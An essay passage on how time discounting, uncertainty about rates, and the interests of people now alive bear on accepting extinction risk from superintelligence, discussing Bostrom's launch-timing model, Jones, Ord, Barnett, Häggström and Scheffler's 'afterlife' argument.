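Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers how Ramsey could have said both things. He may have changed his mind between 1925 and 1928, or he may have written more respectably for a journal than he spoke to friends after dinner. Dasgupta prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the two statements don't conflict, because the talk was about Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper was about the rate a society should use.

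For a danger forty years away, it matters whose later life we discount. A woman of thirty who cares little about her life after seventy may be imprudent. Sidgwick would have said so, since he thought that a person's later happiness counts as much as earlier happiness when both are equally certain. But the loss is her own, and there is a good case for letting her decide how much of her income to spend on avoiding it. Her discount rate gives her no similar authority over a boy of ten, who will be fifty when the danger comes. He has not agreed to that rate, and his death will not be distant for him when it happens.

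Asking the boy would not settle the matter either, because at ten he may hardly care about reaching fifty, while at forty-nine he will care a great deal. Anyone who bases policy on people's preferences has to choose between their present preferences and their later ones. Interest rates reflect what savers and borrowers want now, and children have almost no influence on them.

Some ways of discounting are self-defeating even for someone who considers only herself. Suppose she gives half weight to everything more than a year away but otherwise does not discount, and she can prevent a harm of 100 units by giving up 60 units in any year before it happens. Today the harm counts as only 50, so she refuses to give up 60 to prevent it. Giving up 60 in two years counts as a loss of only 30 now, so she plans to do it then. But in two years she faces the same choice and refuses again. She keeps postponing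 until the harm is a year away, when it may be too late to prevent it. Rizzo and Whitman say economists treat this kind of inconsistency as a sign of irrationality. A constant discount rate avoids it but produces the absurd ratios over centuries.

### When the right rate is in doubt

Someone who finds both sides partly convincing might think that the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, and settle on 4 per cent as a compromise. This is a mistake, for a reason that Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, explained. What one should average is the weights, and not the rates. If the rate *r* has probability *p*, the average weight after *t* years is the sum, over all the possible rates, of

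*p* × 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

A death forty years from now has 67 per cent of the weight of a death today if the discount rate is 1 per cent a year, and 7 per cent if the rate is 7 per cent. The average of these two weights is 37 per cent, which is what a single rate of about 2.5 per cent would give. The average of the two rates, 4 per cent, would give only 21 per cent. As the delay grows, the equivalent single rate falls further below 4 per cent.

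| Delay | Average of the weights at 1% and 7% | Single rate with the same effect | Weight at a flat 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 83% | 3.7% | 82% |
| 10 years | 71% | 3.5% | 68% |
| 20 years | 54% | 3.1% | 46% |
| 40 years | 37% | 2.5% | 21% |
| 100 years | 19% | 1.7% | 2% |

The equivalent rate falls because discounting at 7 per cent leaves almost no weight after a century, so nearly all of the average comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 per cent. Weitzman proved that the equivalent rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the delay becomes very long. *Determining Benefits and Costs for Future Generations* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with the same pair of rates. At a flat 4 per cent, $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $18.32 today, but averaging the weights for 1 and 7 per cent makes it worth about ten times as much.

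Weitzman was writing about events generations or centuries away, so the effect may not matter at forty years. According to Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* (2019), it is unimportant for dates within about fifty years, given a realistic amount of uncertainty about the rate. That is right if the possible rates are close together. If they were 3 and 5 per cent, the average weight at forty years would be 22 per cent, compared with 21 per cent at a flat 4 per cent. But people who disagree about the ethics of discounting favour rates much further apart than that, and in the example above the correct average is nearly twice the weight given by the compromise.

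The calculation is more complicated when the doubt is about what investments will earn, which was Weitzman's subject. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that one could average future values instead of present values. A pound invested for forty years grows to £1.49 at 1 per cent and £14.97 at 7 per cent, an average of £8.23. On that basis, a pound in forty years is worth only 12 pence today, which is equivalent to a rate of 5.4 per cent. Over longer periods this equivalent rate rises towards the highest possible one. Gollier and Weitzman later concluded together that the rate should decline over time.

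Doubt about ethics is easier to handle, at least if both views agree on how bad a death today is. They then disagree only about what fraction of that weight to give a death in forty years, and one should average the two fractions according to how likely each view is to be correct. (Not all philosophers accept that people should average over moral views as they would over facts.) Anyone who thinks temporal neutrality is as likely as not to be correct should therefore give a death in forty years at least half the weight of a death today, however high a discount rate the other view recommends.

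### The effect of delay in one model

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose planner also counts the welfare of people not yet born, shows how delay and impatience work together. The paper works out what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, for ever, to remove a risk of extinction:

share = 1 − *e*^(−*ρL*)

Here *ρ* is the rate of time preference and *L* is the expected loss of welfare from the risk. In the version below, consumption grows by 30 per cent a year after AI takes over the economy, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare.

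Growiec and Prettner first consider a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. They then add a 10 per cent risk that humanity, if it survives the first danger, goes extinct fifty years later. Adding this second risk seems to make little difference, because the planner is already willing to give up most of what there is to avoid the first. The last column shows what the planner would give up to avoid the delayed risk alone, calculated from the welfare losses that the shares imply.

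| Rate of time preference | 10% risk now | Both risks | 10% risk after 50 years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 98% | over 99% | 97% |
| 3% | 87% | 94% | 55% |
| 5% | 81% | 85% | 23% |

At a discount rate of 1 per cent, delaying extinction by fifty years barely changes what the planner would pay. At 5 per cent, the delay reduces the payment from 81 to 23 per cent of consumption. In welfare terms, extinction after fifty years is 83 per cent as bad as immediate extinction at a discount rate of 1 per cent, 38 per cent at 3 per cent, and 16 per cent at 5 per cent.

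These shares are higher than the ordinary discount weights for fifty years, which are about 61, 22 and 8 per cent, because people in the model become enormously rich and much of the welfare that extinction would destroy lies in the later years. Rising wealth therefore increases what humanity has to lose, although it is normally a reason to discount future money. If growth were 5 per cent instead of 30, the 16 per cent share would fall to 10.

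The paper also calculates how long extinction would have to be delayed for the planner to accept its certainty in return for 30 per cent growth until then. The answer is 42 years at a 3 per cent rate of time preference and 30 years at 5 per cent. On these assumptions, a moderately impatient planner would accept roughly the forty-year horizon considered here. But these figures assume that *η*, which measures how fast extra wealth loses its value in Ramsey's formula, is 1. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, at which the planner would insist on 196 years at 3 per cent and 118 years at 5 per cent. In this case, how much people would enjoy becoming extremely rich affects the required delay more than how impatient they are.

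### Reasons for favouring the present

Beard and Kaczmarek defend a preference for the present without claiming that earlier welfare is more valuable. A parent can care more about her own child than about a stranger's without thinking her child's welfare is worth more, and people alive now may have similar reasons to care more about one another. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that favouring the present probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

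Most of the reasons they discuss for giving later deaths less weight have little bearing on people already alive. One is that later generations will be richer, so it is unfair to ask the present one to sacrifice for them. But a woman who dies at fifty in a rich world has not obviously had a better life than one who dies at eighty today. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests another reason, that a generation may care more about its children than about remote descendants. He notes, though, that what matters is distance in the family tree, and a daughter will be just as close a relative in forty years. A third reason is that future people's existence depends on what we do now, which is not true of anyone already born.

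A thought experiment by Harry Lloyd seems to support discounting more directly. Betty is trapped in a bunker with the controls for two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a different town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can stop only one. Lloyd thinks she has a stronger duty to the first town, because she and its residents can influence more of the same future events and so have more potential responsibilities in common. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that merely potential responsibilities can create such a duty. Even if Lloyd is right, the example supports only a very low discount rate. Because the towns are so similar in size, any rate above 0.3 per cent a year is enough to favour the first, and at that rate a death in forty years would count 89 per cent as much as a death today.

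Beard and Kaczmarek base their own argument on people's ability to help those who live later but not those who lived earlier. They compare this to a mining accident in which a narrow tunnel lets people pass from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Miners from either shaft can rescue those trapped in B, but only miners in A can rescue those trapped in A. A miner in A should therefore help the people around her first, even though everyone's life is equally valuable.

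For AI, this is a reason to leave some of the work to people in twenty or thirty years, who will know more about the danger. It does not make deaths in forty years less important, and it assumes that those people will act in time. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they have no answer yet for cases where we are confident that later people will not help. They also observe that if a catastrophe is coming, later generations may be worse off than we are. The argument from equality would then be a reason to care more about them.

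Their conclusion about existential risk depends on two claims. The first is that time preference only slightly reduces our obligation to prevent extinction. They do not specify a rate, and the claim is true only if the rate is low. HM Treasury's rate of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference reduces the weight of a death forty years from now by 18 per cent, but a rate of 5 per cent reduces it by 86 per cent.

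The second claim is that time preference reduces our obligation to prevent extinction much less than our obligation to make the far future slightly better, so preventing extinction becomes more important by comparison. This is a good reply to someone who wants to hurry towards colonising space. But someone who is indifferent to extinction in forty years is more likely to be comparing it with problems today, such as malaria, and in that comparison the full discount makes preventing extinction less important.

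Beard and Kaczmarek also propose that it is fair to ask present people to pay for future benefits if the benefits exceed the costs by more than the long-term interest rate. At 5 per cent over forty years, the benefits must be at least seven times the cost. Before discounting, Shulman and Thornley's package returns about three times its cost on their cautious assumptions, which fails the test, and about 27 times on the ones they consider more reasonable, which passes easily. If the value placed on a life rises by 2 per cent a year, the cautious return increases to about seven times the cost, almost exactly the threshold.

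## The view that mortal people have reason to accept much of the risk

Discounting reduces the weight of distant benefits as well as distant extinction, and superintelligence might bring very large benefits. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that a friendly superintelligence could speed up medicine enough to cure the diseases of old age and restore old people to youthful health. Someone who cares only about people now alive would then have reason to want it built soon enough for them to benefit, even at considerable risk.

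Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison opponents have made. A patient with advanced coronary disease might live for several months without an operation, with a small chance of dying each day that adds up. Bypass surgery could kill the patient today, but success would bring many healthy years. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the operation is, how quickly surgeons are improving, and how much longer and better the patient's life would be afterwards.

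### The break-even risk

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the mortality hazard (the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes) of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

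(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If success would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk is 33 per cent (1 − 40/60). If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life today, it rises to 67 per cent.

In the 97 per cent figure, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. With a constant mortality hazard *m* and a discount rate *ρ*, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(*m* + *ρ*) years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44 per cent.

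Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He allows for this by counting each extra year as worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics studies. With his middle value for that rate and no discounting, the break-even risk is 93 per cent. With 3 per cent discounting as well, it is about 35 per cent, which is far below 97 per cent but still much higher than most people would accept.

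### When to launch

The real choice includes waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the best number of years to wait is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *t*\* is the best delay in years, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the chance falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10 per cent a year gives 0.105.
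- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- *ρ* is the rate of pure time preference.

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the quantity in brackets without discounting is 0.5 × (0.025 + 0.105) / (0.025 − 0.0007), or about 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best delay of 9.4 years. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the quantity in brackets rises to 3.30 and the best delay to 11.3 years.

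Behind the formula is a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

At that point, waiting a little longer would no longer add enough safety to make up for the people who would die during the wait. The initial risk affects how long it takes to reach that point but not the level of risk that remains. In the example, a person who follows the rule accepts a 19 per cent chance of extinction without discounting, or 15 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

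The table gives the best delay for other rates of safety progress, all starting from a 50 per cent risk. In the last column, life after success is twice as good as life now.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29.1 years | none |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
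| 20% | 7.3 years | 7.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favour an early launch. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. If research reduces it quickly, a few years of waiting are enough.

The model probably overstates how much people lose by waiting, because it uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. This gives the correct average of 40 remaining years, but most deaths come late in life, and the world's death rate is about 0.8 per cent a year. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If it were 1 per cent at the time of launch, the same formula would give a delay of about 17 years and a risk at launch of 8 per cent without discounting, or nearly 20 years and 6 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

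Bostrom also considers that safety research may progress unevenly. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once they have such a system, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with their research. He expects rapid progress then for weeks or months, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out. In this version of the model, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developing the system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before putting it into wide use.

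He adds safety tests to the same model. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its risk at that moment. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

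Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military projects, or could become a permanent ban. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might also advance more suddenly once the pause ended. He does not conclude that governments should reject a pause.

### Why discounting can favour either delay or haste

In the example above, discounting lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, even though impatience might seem to favor an earlier launch. The model at first treats a year of life after success as no better than a year now, and people who survive the wait live through those years anyway, so success only adds life many decades or centuries later. Discounting greatly reduces the value of that later life. A failed launch also takes away the next few decades, which keep much more of their value. Discounting therefore reduces the possible gain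 from a launch much more than the possible loss, which favors a longer delay.

The result changes if life after success is much better than life now, because each year of waiting then postpones the improvement. If life becomes twice as good, the best delay in the same example is 9.2 years without discounting but only 6.7 at a discount rate of 3 per cent. If it becomes ten times as good, the best delays are 9.1 and 4.1 years respectively. A higher discount rate shortens the best delay if life after success is more than about 23 per cent better than life now, and lengthens it if the improvement is smaller.

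In this example, with a discount rate of 3 per cent, even an unlimited improvement in life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34 per cent. If the risk were higher, people would do better to wait for more safety research, because they would lose that entire future if they died in the launch.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

The size of the acceptable risk also depends on whether people would gain longer lives or only more wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, first assuming a death rate of 1 per cent a year with or without the AI, and then assuming that the AI, if it succeeds, cuts that rate to 0.5 per cent.

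The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which here means *η* from Ramsey's formula, the speed at which extra consumption loses value.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, mortality also halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of satisfaction, so people will risk a great deal to become very rich. At 2 or above, the satisfaction that consumption can provide has a limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent at a risk aversion of 2, and 2.6 per cent at 3.

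Longer life does not lose its value in this way, because the people who gain it are trading one risk of death for another. Jones discounts at 1 per cent a year in addition to mortality, so halving the mortality hazard reduces the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent. This makes the rest of a person's life worth a third more, which justifies a risk of 25 per cent even if extra wealth is worth nothing. (His calculation is for a planner who also counts future births, but someone who considered only their own life and discounted at 1 per cent would get the same answer.)

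Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people, and so might reasonably accept more risk. In his simplest model, the best choice also depends heavily on the yearly risk of extinction. Each year of using AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If risk aversion is 1, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, it is best not to use the AI at all.

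That version assumes no economic growth without AI. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model by letting the economy grow by 2 per cent a year even without it. The best period for using AI then falls from 37 to 15 years in one example, and to zero in another. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that would reduce AI's yearly risk by 5 or 10 per cent of its initial level. The pause helps only when people put a high value on extra wealth and either discount the future little or get the larger reduction. Because the benefit in this model is better living standards, people who discount the future more have more reason to hurry, as in Bostrom's model when life after success is much better.

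### When discounting makes no difference

In one type of choice, people can agree about the acceptable risk even if they disagree about discounting. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, considers a technology that would either kill everyone at once or permanently make life *k* times as good. Let *V* be the value of the future without it, found by adding up everyone's welfare at each date after multiplying by the discount weight for that date. If humanity survives with probability *s*, using the technology is worth *s* × *kV*. This is more than *V* whenever

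*s* > 1 / *k*

The discount weights appear only in *V*, which is on both sides and cancels. Whether the discount rate was zero or 5 per cent, a technology that made life twice as good would justify a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and one that made it ten times as good would justify a 90 per cent risk. Population also cancels, so the result is the same for someone who counts only people now alive, even though their number falls to zero over the next century or so.

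Ord finds the 90 per cent figure a little disconcerting, but he points out that something can be worth a high price without that price being a good deal. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells one for a dollar. Similarly, the technology being worth a 90 per cent risk would not be a reason to take that risk if people could get the same technology more safely by developing it slowly.

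The proof applies only if the technology improves life by the same proportion at every date and leaves the number of people alive at each date unchanged. Life extension breaks the second condition because it adds years mostly in the distant future, which is why discounting at 3 per cent reduced Bostrom's break-even risk from 97 to 44 per cent. Ord also notes that discounting matters when people trade years of delay for a lower risk, which is the choice in Bostrom's timing model.

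### Barnett's case against delay

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster development because it could benefit billions of people alive today. He regards effects over millions or billions of years as too uncertain to outweigh those benefits. He also thinks that if AI destroyed humanity, the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. On this view, the main loss would be the deaths of eight billion people, which should be weighed against the lives that AI could save.

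Barnett argues that AI's potential to kill everyone and its potential to cure diseases are closely linked. Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone assume that it would be extraordinarily capable, and a system that powerful could probably also cure diseases. He doubts that developers could avoid the danger by building only specialised medical AI. Medical progress depends on many other parts of the economy (hospitals could not have had MRI scanners without an industry to produce liquid helium), so he expects most of the benefit to come from systems that can do many kinds of work.

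He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. He says that in the second case, nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 620 million in ten years, which is fewer than Barnett's figure. He is still right to reject his second trade, because one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A year's delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so the first year of waiting removes five points and is easily worth it.

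Even this threshold is too favorable to launching early, because it assumes that superintelligence would save everyone as soon as it launched. Bostrom, writing about slightly less advanced AI, says that new treatments would still have to go through trials and then take time to reach most of the world.

Barnett's support for acceleration therefore depends mainly on his factual beliefs that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would do little to reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and corrected it. But this kind of learning requires people to survive the failures, and nobody would be left to learn from an AI that had killed everyone. A commenter called titotal also pointed out that if society learns to handle a technology by using it, very fast progress leaves less time to learn.

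### Consent and the people who would die

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out what people want. If someone asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he thinks few would say even 1 per cent and most would find the question absurd. He argues that imposing a much larger risk on them because it raises their life expectancy would be paternalistic. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

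Bostrom has answered a similar complaint by returning to the surgery analogy. The patient makes the final decision, but working out the odds beforehand is still useful. He also thinks people's stated wishes may not match their interests, because they can misjudge the risk or fail to imagine how good life might become.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But the analogy with surgery fails on the point Häggström cares about, because if a few people decided to go ahead with superintelligence, everyone would face the risk, including those who had refused. A doctor normally cannot operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if refusing would be a mistake.

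Other critics have focused on what the 97 per cent figure would permit. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that would die. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people, which nearly everyone would consider monstrous, would then pass the same test, as long as the remaining 3 per cent could expect more than 1,400 years each. One critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people, because the survivors could have descendants.

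Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random group of people might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. Someone who cares about equality might also object to the great difference between those who die and those who live for centuries.

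These replies show that he does not endorse the killing, but they also limit what his argument can establish. If a rise in life expectancy cannot justify killing most people to benefit the rest, it is not enough to justify exposing everyone to a high risk either. The justification would also depend on whether people had agreed to the risk and whether they could get the benefit in a less dangerous way.

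### Whether longer lives would follow

The argument assumes that a superintelligence that did not kill people would greatly extend their lives. It might fail because ageing is harder to treat than Bostrom expects, or because only the rich could afford the treatment. Such doubts make little difference in the undiscounted model. If success had only a 10 per cent chance of extending life to 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the average would still be 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77 per cent.

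With a discount rate of 3 per cent, however, the same 10 per cent chance reduces the break-even risk to about 7 per cent. Without discounting, the benefit is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs an ordinary lifetime. Discounting prevents this, and so would judging a life of 1,400 years to be less than 35 times as good as one of 40.

Critics have suggested that people might also live longer through biotechnology or cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but he thinks research on ageing has been slow and few people are willing to choose cryonics.

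### People who do not yet exist

Bostrom's model gives no weight to people who will live later. This surprised Häggström, because Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to debates about extinction. Bostrom sees concern for existing people as only one part of a reasonable moral view and thinks it is useful to examine each part separately.

Even a modest concern for later people makes a large difference to the best time to launch. In the example with a 50 per cent initial risk falling by 10 per cent a year, launching at the best time for people now alive gives them an average of about 910 more years. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

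### The conflict between young and old

People of different ages would choose different launch dates if each replaced the average mortality hazard in Bostrom's formula with their own. An 80-year-old with a 6 per cent chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk falls to about 36 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, that takes about three years.

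A healthy 20-year-old has no such reason to hurry, because Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the annual risk of dying that she already has. If future years are not discounted and the launch would not improve her quality of life, she gains nothing from an early launch and should wait until ageing begins to raise her risk of dying. If that risk reaches 0.35 per cent a year in her late forties, her best launch date is nearly thirty years away, when the risk of extinction will be below 3 per cent.

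Bostrom says that people who are ill, poor or unhappy should also prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Many moral views give extra weight to helping those who are worst off, and he thinks this favours launching sooner than the average person would choose. He rejects the view that about seventy years is a full life and further years add little, which would favour the young and a later launch. He argues that extra years in old age seem unattractive because they usually bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might prevent.

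He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. These patients clearly valued staying alive, but the study does not show that they would risk the lives of younger people to do so.

Family ties may soften the conflict. A grandmother might prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young man might accept more risk in the hope of saving his parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

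The delay could also continue indefinitely. If the people in charge are healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, their equally healthy successors may make the same choice. Each group's decision would be reasonable for its own members, but everyone would eventually die without the treatment.

### If superintelligence is forty years away

Suppose that superintelligence will arrive in forty years and nothing can change the date. A woman who is sixty today will almost certainly die before then, so she has little reason to fear that it will kill her or to hope that it will make her young again. If she ignores the danger because she expects to be dead by then, she cannot also accept it for the sake of a longer life.

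For people who will still be alive, the time until launch does not change which risks are worth taking. In Bostrom's model, 37 per cent of people now alive would survive for forty years. This share multiplies both the gain from a successful launch and the loss from a failed one, so it cancels, much as discounting does in Ord's proof. The break-even risk remains 97 per cent, although people alive today have much less to gain or lose.

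But if people can change the date, the woman of sixty is no longer indifferent. She has nothing to lose from extinction after her death, and a great deal to gain from bringing superintelligence forward to when she is seventy. A boy of ten has reason to prefer a delay. If a launch today carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, it will be 17 per cent in ten years and less than 1 per cent in forty. He will probably still be alive at fifty to benefit from the safer launch.

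Slower ageing would bring their interests closer together. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, they would be less likely to die while waiting fifty years for superintelligence than they are now while waiting ten.

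## Whether extinction after one's own death matters to the living

A woman of sixty who expects to die before superintelligence arrives would lose none of her own years if it killed everyone else. But she may have a grandson of ten, who would be fifty if it arrived in forty years. She may also want humanity to continue, quite apart from anyone she knows.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process in which people die, from "Being Extinct", the state afterwards, when nobody exists. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in Going Extinct. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of everything that will then never happen.

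The views differ on whether it would be bad if everyone freely decided to have no children. The philosopher Jan Narveson sees nothing bad in that, whereas Sidgwick thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If AI killed everyone, that would be bad on both views, and the grandson's death would matter on either. The woman can be wholly indifferent only if she cares about nobody who outlives her and about nothing that needs people to continue it.

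### Scheffler's two cases

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argued that hardly anyone is indifferent to human extinction after their own death. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. The lectures became part of a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies by other philosophers.

In Scheffler's first case, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. The collision will cause you no pain. Scheffler thinks most people would still be deeply dismayed, which suggests that they care about more than their own experiences. He answers the objection that they mind only their present distress by arguing that they would not be distressed if the later event did not matter to them.

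The news would also affect what people thought worth doing. A scientist may work happily on a cancer cure she doesn't expect to see, because it will help patients after she dies. If those patients will never exist, she has much less reason to continue. The same is true of reforming an institution or keeping a tradition alive.

But the asteroid kills people's friends and children, and that alone would explain their horror. Scheffler therefore turns to a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live a normal lifespan, and the only people missing are those not yet conceived. James imagines widespread apathy and despair, even about music, food and sex. Scheffler does not insist on every detail, but he assumes that people in such a world would lose confidence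 in the value of many of their activities.

He then points out that world leaders hold no crisis meetings about the fact that everyone now alive will die fairly soon. Yet people would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, although it would not shorten any living person's life. He concludes that, in this respect, the arrival of unknown future people "matters more to us than our own survival".

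A more selfish explanation is that nobody would look after the last generation in its old age. Scheffler accepts this as part of the explanation, but he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly if robots could provide the care.

He concludes mainly that people need humanity to have a future for many of their own purposes to make sense, whether or not they are willing to sacrifice much for it. But he allows that relief from severe pain would matter just as much in an infertile world, and that friendship would probably keep much of its importance.

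### Applying the argument to AI

Scheffler suggests that people need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite period after they die. He does not think they need it to last forever. He discusses Alvy Singer, a boy in the film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. If extinction comes in forty years and the woman of sixty dies at eighty-five, humanity will outlast her by only fifteen years, well short of the long period Scheffler describes.

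A bigger difference is that the people in Scheffler's cases know that humanity will die out. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can reasonably expect her work to outlive her, and many people who believe in such risks carry on much as before. So the argument does not imply that people will despair about AI.

The risk of extinction after a person's death can still give her a reason to care. Scheffler distinguishes between believing that humanity has a future and humanity actually having one. He imagines a world where everyone is infertile and a drug would make people falsely believe that others will come after them. Their work would seem important to them again, but he thinks that before taking the drug they would regard this as a mistake rather than a solution. If the value of a project depends on what really happens, a 10 per cent risk of extinction threatens that value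 whether or not anyone feels dismayed. Suppose a cancer researcher's results would help the same number of patients every year, starting twenty years from now and ending a hundred years from now. Extinction in forty years would eliminate three-quarters of that benefit.

The loss might be smaller if, as Barnett expects, the AI built a civilisation of its own. Scheffler thinks a new species of non-human persons might be some consolation for the end of humanity, depending on what its members were like and how their history was connected to ours. But he doubts it would seem as good as our own survival, partly because people could not imagine themselves at home among such beings in the way they can among their descendants.

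### Replies to Scheffler

*Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book of the same title, describes a reply by Susan Wolf, who doubts that the end of humanity should deprive people's lives of value. She accepts that the news would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Even if the world were going to end in eighty years, Alvy would have plenty of time to use his homework.

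Scheffler partly allows for this in his lectures. He distinguishes the claim that people would lose confidence in their activities from the claim that they would be right to. He thinks they would be right to lose confidence in cancer research, but he is unsure about scholarship. A historian who lost interest in Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or might have discovered that the work had always depended on later readers.

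Wolf is persuasive about activities that are complete in themselves, such as comforting a friend or playing music. She argues that life before extinction could still be good. But someone can agree with that and still think extinction would be a terrible loss, so her reply does not support indifference to it.

Harry Frankfurt makes a similar objection about everything people value for its own sake. He also questions whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as it looks, since it may be little more than a product of natural selection. Scheffler had anticipated this point. An evolutionary explanation of parental love does not show that parents don't really love their children, and the same is true of the wish for humanity to continue. That seems enough to answer the question of whether extinction matters to people now alive. It does not show that the wish is noble, but Scheffler's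 argument does not require it to be.

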